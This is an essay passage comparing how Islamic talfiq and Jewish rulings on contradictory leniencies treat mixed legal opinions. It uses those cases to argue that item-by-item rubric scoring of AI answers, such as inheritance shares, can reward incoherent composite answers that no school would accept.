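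The schools disagree about whether dogs are a source of filth, and the two tests give different results here. When asked whether a person could follow the Malikis on dogs alone, the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia replied that a Shafi'i may follow the Maliki rules on filth if he also follows the Maliki rules on purification and prayer. It quoted Ibn Hajar, who set the same condition for anyone relying on the Maliki opinion that removing filth before prayer is only recommended. Sedick, in *Does Ibn Ziyad's View on Talfiq Consider Wudu and Tahara as a Single Act?*, considers a Hanafi with a wound who follows the Shafi'is on ablution and then prays by Hanafi rules with dog hair on his clothes. He thinks Ibn Ziyad's distinction would permit this. Ibn Hajar's test would not, because Hanafis would object to the bleeding and Shafi'is to the dog hair.

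Dependence explains better than chapter headings why ablution and prayer belong together while prayer and fasting do not, but it produces overlapping units. Suppose a man washes in a way that both Hanafis and Shafi'is accept, touches his wife, and prays the noon prayer as a Hanafi. Without washing again, he prays the afternoon prayer as a Shafi'i, in a way that Hanafis reject. Under Ibn Hajar's rule, the noon prayer is valid and the afternoon prayer is not, even though the same ablution served for both. Ibn Hajar's unit is each prayer together with whatever it depends on. A person can still change schools between prayers, as Karamali allows, but may have to wash again first.

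Linking matters in this way also makes it harder to borrow from another school. A Shafi'i who wants one Maliki ruling about dogs has to learn how Malikis wash and pray. A lenient opinion from within his own school is easier to adopt. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office mentions al-Nawawi's opinion that a pig's impurity, unlike a dog's, can be cleaned off without seven washings and soil. A preacher working among people who keep pigs could rely on this opinion without changing the rest of his practice.

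Few of these writers require consistency across a lifetime. Islamweb's *Guidelines on Following the Four Madhhabs and Moving Between Them* lets people follow different schools on different issues but forbids combining them within "a single act of worship" if each school would then consider the act invalid. That wording is compatible with both Ibn Ziyad's view and Ibn Hajar's, since they disagree about how much a single act includes.

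### When afternoon becomes evening

In Jewish law, the dispute about the unit is clearest in the rules for the afternoon and evening prayers. In the Mishnah, the Sages, who are the majority, allow the afternoon prayer until evening. Rabbi Yehuda allows it only until *plag ha-mincha*, which is 1¼ seasonal hours before the end of the day. A seasonal hour is one twelfth of the daytime. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Tefillat Arvit (2)*, medieval authorities assumed that the evening prayer may begin as soon as the time for the afternoon prayer is over. The two opinions therefore also differ on when the evening prayer may begin.

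The Talmud tries to settle the matter by looking at what leading rabbis did. Rav said the Sabbath evening prayer while it was still day, which supports Rabbi Yehuda. Rav Huna and other rabbis waited until night, which supports the Sages. Because nobody had ruled for either side, the Talmud concludes that a person who follows either opinion is right. Yeshivat Har Etzion calls this "quite stunning", because the Talmud normally follows the majority or uses its other rules to choose an opinion.

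Suppose the day runs from 6:00 a.m. to 6:00 p.m., so that a seasonal hour is 60 minutes and plag ha-mincha is at 4:45 p.m. (On a fifteen-hour day ending at 8:00 p.m., a seasonal hour would be 75 minutes and plag ha-mincha would be at about 6:26 p.m.) A person could arrange the two prayers in four ways.

| Afternoon prayer | Evening prayer | Rabbi Yehuda | The Sages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:30 | 5:30 | Accepts both | Reject the evening prayer as too early |
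| 5:15 | 6:30 | Rejects the afternoon prayer as too late | Accept both |
| 5:15 | 5:30 | Rejects the afternoon prayer | Reject the evening prayer |
| 4:30 | 6:30 | Accepts both | Accept both |

The example treats the end of the day as one moment, but authorities disagree about whether the Sages meant sunset or the appearance of the stars. Peninei Halakha's *The B'dieved Custom Linking Minchah to Ma'ariv Before Its Proper Time* reports that most choose the latter.

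The person who prays at 5:15 and 5:30 takes both leniencies. He treats the time between 4:45 and 6:00 as afternoon for one prayer and as evening for the other, which later authorities call tartei de-satrei. He could avoid the contradiction by believing that evening began at 5:20, but no authority put the boundary there, so he would be inventing a third view. The contradiction arises because he claims to rely on both Rabbi Yehuda and the Sages.

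The inconsistency also depends on the afternoon and evening prayers sharing a single time boundary. The *Arukh Ha-shulchan*, a nineteenth-century code, says that Rabbi Yehuda and the Sages disagreed only about the afternoon prayer, and that both allowed the evening prayer before dark. It argues that the evening prayer corresponds to the burning of the remains of sacrifices in the Temple, which could begin during the day. If that is right, the Sages' opinion alone would permit prayers at 5:15 and 5:30, and the person would not be combining two opinions. Yeshivat Har Etzion considers this hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the Talmud and the medieval authorities.

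### For life, within one day or not at all

The Talmud says that a person may follow either opinion but doesn't say for how long. Someone might pray at 4:30 and 5:30 on Monday, as Rabbi Yehuda allows, and at 5:15 and 6:30 on Tuesday, as the Sages allow. Each day's prayers would fully satisfy one authority, but he would be treating 5:30 as evening on Monday and 5:15 as afternoon on Tuesday.

The Rosh, who died in Toledo in 1327, and the students of Rabbenu Yonah, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, imply that he should instead choose one opinion and keep to it. The Meiri, a Provençal commentator of about the same time, thought the contradiction mattered only within a single day, so he would allow both Monday's and Tuesday's prayers but forbid praying at both 5:15 and 5:30 on Wednesday. He also mentioned people who would allow Wednesday's prayers, according to OU Torah's *Contradictory Times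 for Mincha and Maariv*. Yeshivat Har Etzion says that most medieval authorities disagreed with the Meiri and required a lasting choice.

Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard sixteenth-century code, sides with the majority. Karo interprets "either is right" to mean that a person should always keep to one opinion. Someone who follows the Sages may say the afternoon prayer until nightfall but must wait until night to say the evening prayer. Someone who follows Rabbi Yehuda may say the evening prayer after plag ha-mincha but must finish the afternoon prayer by then. OU Torah notes that the *Magen Avraham* and the *Mishnah Berurah*, two influential later commentaries, take "always" to rule out switching opinions from one day to the next. It adds that Karo seemed more open to switching between days in his earlier, longer work, the *Beit Yosef*.

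Whole communities have been less consistent than the code requires individuals to be. Medieval Ashkenazic communities said the evening prayer early, while Sephardic ones generally waited for night. In recent generations, many have switched. Many Sephardic communities now pray early, and many Ashkenazic ones, especially those from Eastern Europe, wait until dark.

### Exceptions for need

Karo relaxes his rule for someone who normally follows the Sages. If that person has already said the evening prayer after plag ha-mincha, or has to say it then because of pressing circumstances, the prayer is valid. Moses Isserles, who added the Ashkenazic rulings to Karo's code, agrees and gives the reverse case. The *Mishnah Berurah* limits this leniency. A person in difficulty may depart from his usual authority on a given day, but he should still follow one authority for both of that day's prayers.

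The same-day limit also has one exception. Some prayers require a quorum of ten, a *minyan*. If a congregation has said the afternoon prayer after plag ha-mincha and could not gather again after dark, the *Mishnah Berurah* lets it say the evening prayer immediately. Peninei Halakha agrees but tells everyone to repeat the Shema after the stars appear, because the early service does not fulfil that separate duty. Where people can stay, it recommends filling the time between the two prayers with Torah study, so that nobody has to rely on the exception.

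Friday evening is harder because beginning the Sabbath early is considered praiseworthy. Some medieval authorities let people say the Friday evening prayer early only if they said the afternoon prayer before plag ha-mincha every day of the week. Rashba wrote that Rav did so. The *Magen Avraham* required the earlier afternoon prayer only on that Friday. Its author thus accepted the Meiri's unit for Friday evenings, although he interpreted Karo's general rule as requiring consistency between days.

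Yaakov of Lisa, a later authority, went further and let a congregation say both prayers after plag ha-mincha on a Friday. The *Mishnah Berurah* permits relying on this only if there is no alternative and the evening prayer falls in the twilight between sunset and the appearance of the stars. OU Torah advises someone whose only congregation prays this way to look for an earlier afternoon service elsewhere. If there isn't one, it advises him to avoid the contradiction by saying the afternoon prayer alone before plag ha-mincha and joining the congregation only for the evening prayer.

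Authorities also disagree about a visitor who normally waits for the stars before saying the evening prayer, but is with a congregation that says both the afternoon and evening prayers early. According to Peninei Halakha, some tell him to join both prayers so that he prays with a minyan, while others tell him to say the afternoon prayer with the congregation and the evening prayer alone after dark. The Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century Lithuanian authority, always preferred to say the evening prayer after dark, even alone.

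The authorities who allow these exceptions think that keeping a congregation together, or welcoming the Sabbath early, justifies some inconsistency, so the exceptions don't depend on any argument that the two leniencies are compatible. Karo reported in the *Beit Yosef* that people commonly said both prayers between plag ha-mincha and night. He found the practice very hard to justify and could suggest only that "regarding prayer they were lenient".

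### The two paths

The Meiri had a precedent for thinking that two contradictory rulings could both stand if they were far enough apart. The Mishnah's tractate on purity describes two paths, one of which has a corpse under it. Anyone who walks along that path becomes ritually impure, but nobody knows which path it is. One man walks along one path and then prepares food that has to stay pure, and another man does the same after walking along the other path.

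Rabbi Yehuda rules that if the two men ask about their status separately, both are pure, and if they ask together, both are impure. Rabbi Yose says that they are impure either way. The Talmud narrows this disagreement by distinguishing three situations. Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator whose notes accompany the text in *Mishnayos Taharos Perek 5 Mishnah 5*, sets them out:

| How they ask | Rabbi Yehuda | Rabbi Yose |
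|---|---|---|
| One after the other | Both pure | Both pure |
| Both at once | Both impure | Both impure |
| One man asks for himself and for the other | Both pure | Both impure |

Bartenura explains that when someone may have become impure in a public place, the law treats him as pure. If two men bring their questions separately, the court must apply that rule to each. But if they come before the court together, a single ruling must cover them both, and the court cannot tell them "you are pure" because one of them certainly isn't.

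Only the last row of the table is in dispute. Rabbi Yehuda thinks a man who asks for himself and his companion is in effect asking two questions, while Rabbi Yose thinks he is asking one question about two people. Bartenura says the law follows Rabbi Yose, and Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, ruled the same way. In Sefaria's text of his code, a man comes and says that he and a companion took the two paths and both handled pure food. Maimonides declares both men impure and tells them to burn the food.

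The result is strange, because how the men ask doesn't affect where the corpse is. Sefaria's text contains two further cases that show the rule's purpose more clearly. In one, a pure man takes one path and a man who is already impure takes the other. The pure man remains pure even if they ask together, because the court can suppose that he took the clean path and the impure man took the other. So asking together does harm only when no single account of the facts would make both men pure.

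In the other case, one man walks along both paths, one after the other. After the first walk he handles pure food, and people eat it. He then goes through a full purification, takes the second path and handles more food. Maimonides rules that the second batch is pure. But if the first batch still exists, Maimonides leaves the status of both in doubt, because one of them must be impure. If the man did not purify himself between the walks, the second batch is certainly impure, because he has taken both paths and so has walked over the corpse. So even for one person, a contradiction between two occasions may stop mattering once nothing from the first still needs a ruling.

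### Acting under doubt

The rule makes more sense as a guide to action than as a way of finding out what happened. YUTorah's *Two Paths* (2006) distinguishes between rules for determining facts and rules for acting when the facts can't be determined. When a court says "treat the man as pure", it is telling each walker only how to behave while his status is uncertain, so it can consistently give both men the same instruction. It could not do so if the instruction meant "he took the clean path".

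This explains the separate rulings but makes the joint ruling harder to explain. If treating a man as pure makes no claim about the facts, the court could tell both men at once to behave as if they were pure. Tosafot similarly thought that biblical law would let both men count as pure even when they ask together, and that the rabbis added the stricter rule.

YUTorah suggests that the men ask a different question when they come together. A man on his own asks, "Am I pure or impure?", and one of the two answers is lenient. Two men together ask, "Which of us is impure?", and each possible answer is good for one of them and bad for the other, so a rule that favours the lenient answer can't be used to decide between them. This also fits the case in which one man was already impure, because one answer then harms nobody.

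A Passover custom follows similar reasoning. People drink four cups of wine at the Passover meal, and the Talmud requires them to lean to one side for only two, but it is unclear whether these are the first two or the last two. Leaning is a rabbinic duty, and the usual rule is to be lenient when a rabbinic duty is in doubt. Applying that rule to each cup separately would let people drink all four without leaning, although everyone agrees that two require it. In practice, people lean for all four. According to YUTorah, the doubt is about which pair requires leaning, and neither answer is more lenient than the other.

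The Talmud accepts a similar pair of rulings about twilight, which may count as day or as night. An *eruv* is food that lets people carry or walk on the Sabbath where they otherwise could not, provided it is in place when the Sabbath begins. In the case summarised in Dafyomi.co.il's *Can We Rule Like Contradictory Leniencies?*, two people each ask a man to make an eruv for them. He sets out the first before the Sabbath, and someone eats it during twilight. He sets out the second during twilight, and someone eats it after dark. Rava accepts both, although the first is valid only if twilight is night and the second only if twilight is day.

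The Talmud compares this with two courtyards that have two houses between them. The people of each courtyard pass through the nearer house and leave their eruv in the farther one. An eruv is not valid in a gatehouse, and people cannot reach theirs through a house whose residents have not joined in. To approve both eruvs, a rabbi would have to call each building a gatehouse for one courtyard and a house for the other. The Talmud rejects both eruvs because this would make a mockery of the Sages' words. It treats twilight differently because it is truly uncertain whether twilight is day or night. The eighteenth-century commentary *Tzlach* adds that even the two twilight eruvs could not both be valid if someone asked about them at once.

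### From doubtful facts to rival opinions

The Meiri used the two paths as a model for choosing between Rabbi Yehuda and the Sages on prayer times. He compared someone who says the evening prayer early on Monday and the afternoon prayer late on Tuesday to the walkers who ask separately, and someone who does both on the same day to the walkers who ask together. The Steipler, a twentieth-century rabbi whom YUTorah cites, explains that the daily prayers are a rabbinic duty, so a person may resolve the doubt leniently each day. But if he says both prayers in the disputed period on the same day, he can no longer treat them as separate doubts.

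Rabbenu Yonah's students and the Rosh could accept the ruling about the paths and still reject the comparison. In the Mishnah, two people ask about two journeys, whereas in the prayer case one person is responsible for both days and remembers on Tuesday what he did on Monday. Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that these authorities likened him to someone who asks about both paths at once, however many days separate the prayers.

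The man who walks both paths at different times is a closer match for the Meiri's case, and Maimonides' ruling on him gives the Meiri some support. By Tuesday, Monday's prayers are over, like food people have already eaten. The comparison is not exact, because the walker has to act without knowing where the corpse is, and nobody can find out. A person who hears that he may follow either Rabbi Yehuda or the Sages can end his uncertainty by choosing one, as the teaching about the two houses requires. The Meiri's position is easiest to defend if the permission to follow either opinion means that the law is still in doubt each day. If the permission is an invitation to choose an authority, Karo's "always" is the more natural reading.

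This case also resembles talfiq. The man who bled and touched his wife can get two favourable answers by asking a different mufti about each event, but not by describing both events to either mufti. In the Mishnah, however, the same court gives both answers and may know that one of the two men is impure. In talfiq, each mufti gives an answer that fits everything else he believes about ablution, and the follower combines the two.

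### One person or two

Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, used the two paths to defend a pair of rulings about travel on the Sabbath. A person may normally walk 2,000 cubits, roughly a kilometre, in any direction from where he rested when the Sabbath began. Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri and the Sages disagreed about a traveller who was asleep on the road at that moment. They also disagreed about whether an ownerless object has its own resting place, which would limit how far anyone could carry it.

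| | A sleeping traveller | An ownerless object |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri | May walk 2,000 cubits (leniency) | Has its own resting place (stringency) |
| The Sages | May walk only four cubits (stringency) | Has no resting place (leniency) |
| The later law | May walk 2,000 cubits | Has no resting place |

The later law adopts both leniencies. Dafyomi.co.il explains that this looks like a contradiction because Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri gave sleepers and ownerless objects a resting place for the same reason, that neither needs to be aware of acquiring it. Rashi, with whom the Rosh agreed, resolved this by giving a different reason for the sleeper, who acquires a resting place because he would do so if he were awake. That reason doesn't apply to objects, which are never awake.

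Nachmanides objected that no early authority had held that position. He accepted that having such a reason available might keep the two rulings from counting as contradictory. His own explanation was that one person in one place may not rely on contradictory leniencies, but different people may each rely on one, as the two walkers do. A rabbi should answer a question about a sleeping traveller as Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri would, and a question about an ownerless object as the Sages would.

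Rashi's and Nachmanides' explanations seem to lead to different results when one person needs both leniencies. Suppose a traveller wakes on the Sabbath, walks 1,500 cubits east and finds an ownerless object, which he carries to a point 1,000 cubits west of where he slept. Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri would allow the walk but not the carrying, because the object ends up 2,500 cubits from its resting place. The Sages would let the object go wherever its finder may go, but they would not have let the traveller leave his four cubits. On Rashi's explanation he has done nothing wrong. On Nachmanides' he has probably relied on contradictory leniencies for one person, although it is unclear whether the whole journey counts as one place. Karo's code gives both leniencies along with Rashi's reason, so anyone who follows it can make the trip.

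Prayer times are simpler under Nachmanides' distinction. At 5:15, one neighbour can say the afternoon prayer, following the Sages, while another says the evening prayer, following Rabbi Yehuda. Neither contradicts himself, provided each follows the same authority for both prayers. If one of them says both prayers at that time, only he contradicts himself.

The seventeenth-century commentator known as the Taz raised a case in which the two leniencies concern the same kind of object. Usually it is more lenient to say that an ownerless object has no resting place. But suppose two people find it together, and their eruvs have shifted their walking limits in opposite directions. If the object has no resting place of its own, it can be taken only where both of them may go, rather than 2,000 cubits in every direction. The Taz appears to say that in this case the object does have a resting place.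 The *Eliyahu Rabbah*, a later commentary, replied that this contradicts the ordinary rule, since whether an object has a resting place cannot depend on whether that helps the people who find it. Other later authorities also rejected the ruling, and one commentator on the Taz argued that the Taz had never meant it.

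## What does scoring each part separately get wrong?

A man dies, and his only heirs are his father's father and one full brother. Abu Hanifa gave the grandfather the whole estate, because he held that a grandfather excludes brothers just as a father does. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools give the grandfather a third of the estate or the same share as a brother, whichever is larger, so here each man gets half. Abu Hanifa's two leading students disagreed with him and also held that the two heirs share. In a report from Ibn Abi Shayba's ninth-century collection, translated by HadithWeb, three of the Prophet's Companions, Ali, Ibn Mas'ud and Zayd ibn Thabit, also give each heir half.

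Suppose a grader asks a model what each man receives and wants to accept both opinions. The item set is {1, 1/2} for the grandfather and {0, 1/2} for the brother. With *item-by-item scoring*, the grader marks each part against its own item set and adds up the marks, so all four combinations get full marks.

| Who gives this answer | Grandfather | Brother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Hanifa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
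| The other three schools | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Nobody | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Nobody | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The composite answer (1, 1/2) gives away one and a half estates, and (1/2, 0) leaves half the estate without an owner. *Whole-answer scoring* rejects both because it checks the complete answer against the joint set, here {(1, 0), (1/2, 1/2)}.

*MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12,500 Arabic inheritance cases, describes two procedures in Islamic law for shares that don't add up to the whole estate. If the prescribed fractions exceed the estate, *awl* reduces them all in proportion. If they fall short and no heir is entitled to the remainder, *radd* redistributes the surplus. Neither procedure can correct the composite answers, because the grandfather and the brother inherit here as residuary heirs, who take whatever the prescribed fractions leave. Reducing 1 and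 1/2 in proportion would give 2/3 and 1/3, which matches neither opinion.

A grader that marks each heir separately can reward an impossible division even when it uses a single reference answer. The MAWARITH cases follow the majority opinion, and one component of the score is the proportion of heirs whose final share is within 0.1 of the reference. If the reference is half each, a model that gives each man 0.59 of the estate gets full marks on this component, although the shares add up to 1.18 estates. The composite answer 1 + 1/2 gets half marks because the brother's share is right. Abu Hanifa's answer gets no marks, so the component ranks both impossible divisions above one that a major school teaches.

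More heirs make the dependence stronger. Malik, in *كتاب الفرائض*, the book of inheritance in his *Muwatta*, discusses a woman who dies leaving a husband, a mother, a full sister and a grandfather. He starts with 1/2 for the husband, 1/3 for the mother, 1/2 for the sister and 1/6 for the grandfather, which adds up to 3/2 of the estate. He then pools the sister's and the grandfather's shares and gives the grandfather twice as much as the sister. Abu Hanifa's rule excludes the sister.

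| | Husband | Mother | Grandfather | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik, after reducing the shares to fit the estate | 9/27 | 6/27 | 8/27 | 4/27 |
| Abu Hanifa's rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

Every heir's share differs between the two rows, even the husband's, though nobody disputes that a childless woman's husband starts with half. Of the 16 combinations the item sets allow, only the two rows themselves add up to exactly one estate.

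### Picking a school at random

Suppose two schools disagree on all *n* parts of a question, and the parts are linked so that only each school's own complete answer is acceptable. The product of the item sets has 2ⁿ members, and the joint set has 2. A model that picks a school at random for each part always gets 100% under item-by-item scoring. Its answer is coherent with probability

2 / 2ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

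This is 50% for two parts, 25% for three, 6.25% for five and about 0.2% for ten. Parts on which the schools agree don't count towards *n*.

A model that strongly favours one school, such as the Hanafi, can still mix schools within an answer. If it chooses between two schools, picking one with probability *p* on each part independently, all *n* parts follow the same school with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9 and five parts, this is about 59%, so the model could mix schools in about two-fifths of its answers. Measuring which school a model favours on separate questions, as *IslamicMMLU* does, therefore can't show whether the model is consistent within one answer.

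For some kinds of question, these figures are an upper bound on the problem. When the parts are things a person does, someone who always meets the stricter requirement may satisfy both schools, which adds to the set of jointly acceptable answers. In the ablution case, only one of the four combinations is void in both schools. Inheritance has no such option, because a larger share for one heir means a smaller share for another.

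Real models don't choose schools by tossing coins, but a model that retrieves each rule separately could easily take its rules from different authorities. Bouchekif and colleagues found that the weaker models they tested often gave shares to distant relatives whom closer relatives exclude. They suggest that a model may copy the outcome of a similar case from its training data, or apply isolated rules without checking that they fit together. They didn't test these explanations directly, and their benchmark doesn't measure how often models mix schools because it follows one opinion.

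### An answer that no expert gave

Checking totals and pairs of answers can't catch every bad combination. Suppose a charity can afford only two of three projects, and each of its three trustees proposes a different pair. If 1 means "fund it" and 0 means "don't", their answers are 110, 101 and 011.

The trustees' answers include both 0 and 1 on every project, so each item set is {0, 1}. Item-by-item scoring gives full marks to all eight possible answers, including 111, which the charity can't afford, and 000, which funds nothing.

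A grader might instead pick one trustee at random and give a mark for each part that matches that trustee's answer. This takes account of how many trustees hold each view. The table shows the expected results.

| Answer | Match with 110 | Match with 101 | Match with 011 | Average | Chance of matching the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
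| 100 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 0 |
| 000 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The best score goes to 111, which no trustee proposed. By symmetry, 101 and 011 score the same as 110.

The difference matters most when developers use the score as a reward in training. A reward based on the item sets is the same for all eight answers, so it doesn't discourage 111. If users prefer generous answers and the developer also rewards user approval, training could push the model towards 111. The reward based on a random trustee is worse because it directly favours 111, so training on it would teach the model to move away from the trustees' real proposals.

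Checking the answer two parts at a time would not catch the mistake. One trustee funds projects 1 and 2, another funds 1 and 3, and another funds 2 and 3, so each pair in 111 matches one trustee's choice. *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to judgment aggregation (the study of how groups combine their members' views), calls a set of statements minimally inconsistent if the whole set is inconsistent but every smaller part of it is consistent. One example is the set "p", "if p then q" and "not q". Under the trustees' spending limit, "fund 1", "fund 2" and "fund 3" are also minimally inconsistent.

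The trustees would also choose 111 if they voted on each project separately, since each project has two votes out of three. Grandi (2014) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority voting on yes-or-no issues always preserves a consistency rule if the rule can be written as a set of conditions that each involve at most two issues. If it can't, voters who each follow the rule can still produce a majority answer that breaks it.

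This is because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so for any two majority answers, at least one voter holds both. Three majorities need not all share a member, and the trustees' three majorities don't.

Following the majority of the four schools on each share would get the grandfather's case right, because three of them hold that he and the brother each get half. The item sets fail in this case because they record that someone gave the grandfather everything and that someone gave the brother half, but not whether it was the same jurist.

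Even when the majority answer is coherent, it can be a poor summary of the experts' views. Suppose five experts answer 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111. The majority answer is 111, but the first three experts each disagree with it on two of the three parts and would agree more with 000. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) discusses this result, known as Anscombe's paradox. A grader who used 111 as the reference would give most of the experts a mark of one-third.

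A better voting procedure won't fully remove the difficulty. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their earlier theorem that no procedure satisfying certain minimal conditions can guarantee consistent collective judgments. But while a court or a board of trustees has to settle on one decision, a grader can keep all three proposals as separate acceptable answers.

### Hamming loss and subset loss

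Machine-learning researchers face the same choice in multi-label classification, where a program decides which of several labels apply to something, such as which topics an article covers. Two common measures of the program's errors are *Hamming loss*, the proportion of labels it gets wrong, and *subset 0/1 loss*, which is 0 if every label is right and 1 otherwise. In the trustees' table, the average match is 1 minus the expected Hamming loss, and the chance of a complete match is 1 minus the expected subset 0/1 loss.

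A program minimises expected Hamming loss by picking the most probable value of each label separately, but it minimises expected subset 0/1 loss by picking the most probable complete combination. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) explains that a program therefore has to capture how the labels depend on one another to do well on subset 0/1 loss, while in theory it can ignore this for Hamming loss.

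A theorem gives two conditions under which the same answer is best on both measures:

1. The labels are independent of one another for the case in question.
2. One complete combination has a probability of at least 1/2.

The second condition works because if a combination has a probability of at least 1/2, so does each of its labels. The grandfather's case meets this condition if the grader draws one of the four Sunni schools at random, since "half each" then has a probability of 3/4. The trustees' case meets neither condition. No proposal has a probability above 1/3, and a trustee who funds project 1 is less likely than the others to fund project 2.

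When both conditions fail, an answer that is best on one measure can be bad on the other. Suppose 49% of experts answer 100, 49% answer 011 and 2% answer 000. Each part has a 51% majority for 0, so the best answer on Hamming loss is 000, which 98% of experts reject as a whole. Its expected subset loss is 0.98, compared with 0.51 for either popular answer. By the same theory, this gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never reach it.

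Scoring only whole answers is the opposite mistake, and it can do even more harm. For *m* > 3 labels, the answer that is best on subset loss can have a Hamming loss almost (m − 2)/(m + 2) higher than necessary. With ten labels, the excess can be almost two-thirds. This happens when one complete answer is slightly more common than any other, but most experts hold answers close to its opposite. In that case, scoring whole answers against a random expert's would favour an eccentric answer. Marking against the joint set avoids this because it gives credit for every acceptable answer rather than favouring the most common one.

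*Multi-label classification* (2020) shows, more reassuringly, that subset loss is never more than the number of labels times Hamming loss, so a program with a Hamming loss close to zero must also have a small subset loss. But no program can get its Hamming loss that low when experts really disagree, because any answer will differ from many of theirs. In the trustees' case, 111 has a Hamming loss of 1/3, so its subset loss can be at most 3 × 1/3 = 1, and it is 1.

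### What scoring rubrics assume

Developers increasingly grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends criteria that a grader can assess in isolation. *GIM* (2026) averages its criterion scores and calls for criteria that each cover one thing, don't overlap and together cover everything. This advice is sensible for most answers, but a rubric that follows it has no place for the requirement that the grandfather's share and the brother's share come from the same opinion.

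The simplest kind of dependence between criteria is duplication. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that overlapping criteria give an answer credit more than once for the same property. In the grandfather's case, one heir's share determines the other's in any coherent answer, so scoring both shares counts one choice twice.

A different kind arises when one criterion matters only if another is met. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of a response that gets credit for using evidence although its facts are wrong. A response can also lose marks for omitting a medical warning although it gave no medical advice. Lv and colleagues reduce such credits and penalties with a graph that shows which criteria depend on which. If *pᵢ* is the judge's score for a criterion and *qⱼ* is the adjusted score of a criterion it depends on, the adjusted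 score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × ∏ⱼ (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

λ is the proportion of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that must hold for the criterion to apply. An answer that uses evidence perfectly but completely fails a strong prerequisite would keep a fifth of the credit.

Lv and colleagues trained two small language models with this method. Compared with a plain weighted sum, it raised the average score over three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for one model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for the other. A harsher method, which gave a criterion no credit if one it depended on failed, scored about 64 for both models, below the plain sum. The researchers think such strict rules are brittle because judges make mistakes about individual criteria. *Interlock* (2026), which concerns AI agents on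 long tasks, uses a form of the harsher method as a diagnostic score, multiplying each criterion's result by the results of the criteria it depends on.

These methods show that dependence matters in practice, but they would not detect a composite answer. They reduce credit when a criterion fails, and in 1 + 1/2 every criterion succeeds because each heir's share is on the list for that heir.

Demanding a perfect score doesn't help either. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) ranks models by how often they meet every criterion of a task, and *KWBench* (2026) gives zero to an answer that fails any mandatory criterion, on the principle that "domain expertise is conjunctive". Both rules are much stricter than adding up marks, but 1 + 1/2 would still pass under both if the only criteria were the two item sets. Whole-answer scoring requires the grader to compare the answer with combinations that someone accepts, rather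 than to require every separate mark.

For the same reason, better statistics can't repair the score afterwards. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that adding points gives the same reward to answers that meet different criteria. They treat the pattern of criteria met and missed as evidence about quality. But all four answers in the grandfather's case get both marks, so their patterns are the same.

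*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined into a score. This brought no consistent improvement, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. That conclusion is in tension with the gains that Lv and colleagues report, although they were training models and this experiment was evaluating rubrics. It must be right for composite answers at least, because no formula can recover information that the verdicts don't contain.

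*Rubricon* (2026) comes closest to making the necessary exception. It advises authors to split any criterion with two requirements, so that a partly correct answer can earn partial credit, but it lets them keep longitude and latitude together because neither is much use alone. The case for keeping the two shares of an estate together is stronger. Half the estate is an acceptable share for the brother only if the grandfather also gets half, whereas a correct longitude is still correct if the latitude is wrong.

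### Why combinations fail

The failures in Islamic and Jewish law have several causes, and a grader needs different knowledge to detect each.

| Cause | Example | What the grader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible total | The grandfather takes everything and the brother takes half | How much there is to divide |
| An act void under every school | A couple marry with neither a guardian nor witnesses | All the conditions each school sets for the act |
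| Contradictory reasons | Someone treats one missing vertebra as a defect in a spine for one purpose but not for another | The reason behind each ruling |

The causes can overlap. In the 1 + 1/2 case, the grandfather gets the whole estate because he excludes the brother, and the brother gets half because the grandfather does not exclude him. These reasons contradict each other, the shares add up to more than the estate, and no school accepts the division. Other cases have only one of the causes. The ablution is void in both schools although the rulings are consistent, while the missing vertebra case involves a contradiction but no void act.

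Impossible totals are the easiest errors to find, because a grader can add fractions without knowing the schools, and everyone agrees that they are errors. But a correct total doesn't prove that an answer is coherent or even correct. In one case that Bouchekif and colleagues describe, the dead person leaves both parents and four half-sisters through the mother. The half-sisters inherit nothing because the father is alive, but in the majority view their existence still reduces the mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6. A model that overlooks this gives the mother 1/3 and the father 2/3, which still add up to 1.

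An answer that combines rules from different schools can still add up to exactly one estate. Suppose the grandfather and the brother survive together with the dead man's father's mother and his mother's mother's mother. The grandmothers' portion is 1/6. Hanafis give all of it to the father's mother because she is the closer relative, while Malikis and Shafi'is divide it equally between the two women. A model could exclude the brother, as Abu Hanifa did, and still divide the sixth. The grandfather then gets 5/6 and each woman gets 1/12, although no Sunni school would divide the estate that way. A grader can't tell from the total whether this is a tolerable third view, like the one later jurists attributed to Ibn Sirin. It might be, since a school supports each of its rules and the rules don't contradict each other.

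An act that is void under every school is harder to find, because the relevant condition may not appear in the question. Someone marking the answers about bleeding and touching would also have to know how the man washed, since Malikis might accept his ablution. Jurists also disagree about whether this is a failure, and those who permit talfiq would keep such an answer in the joint set.

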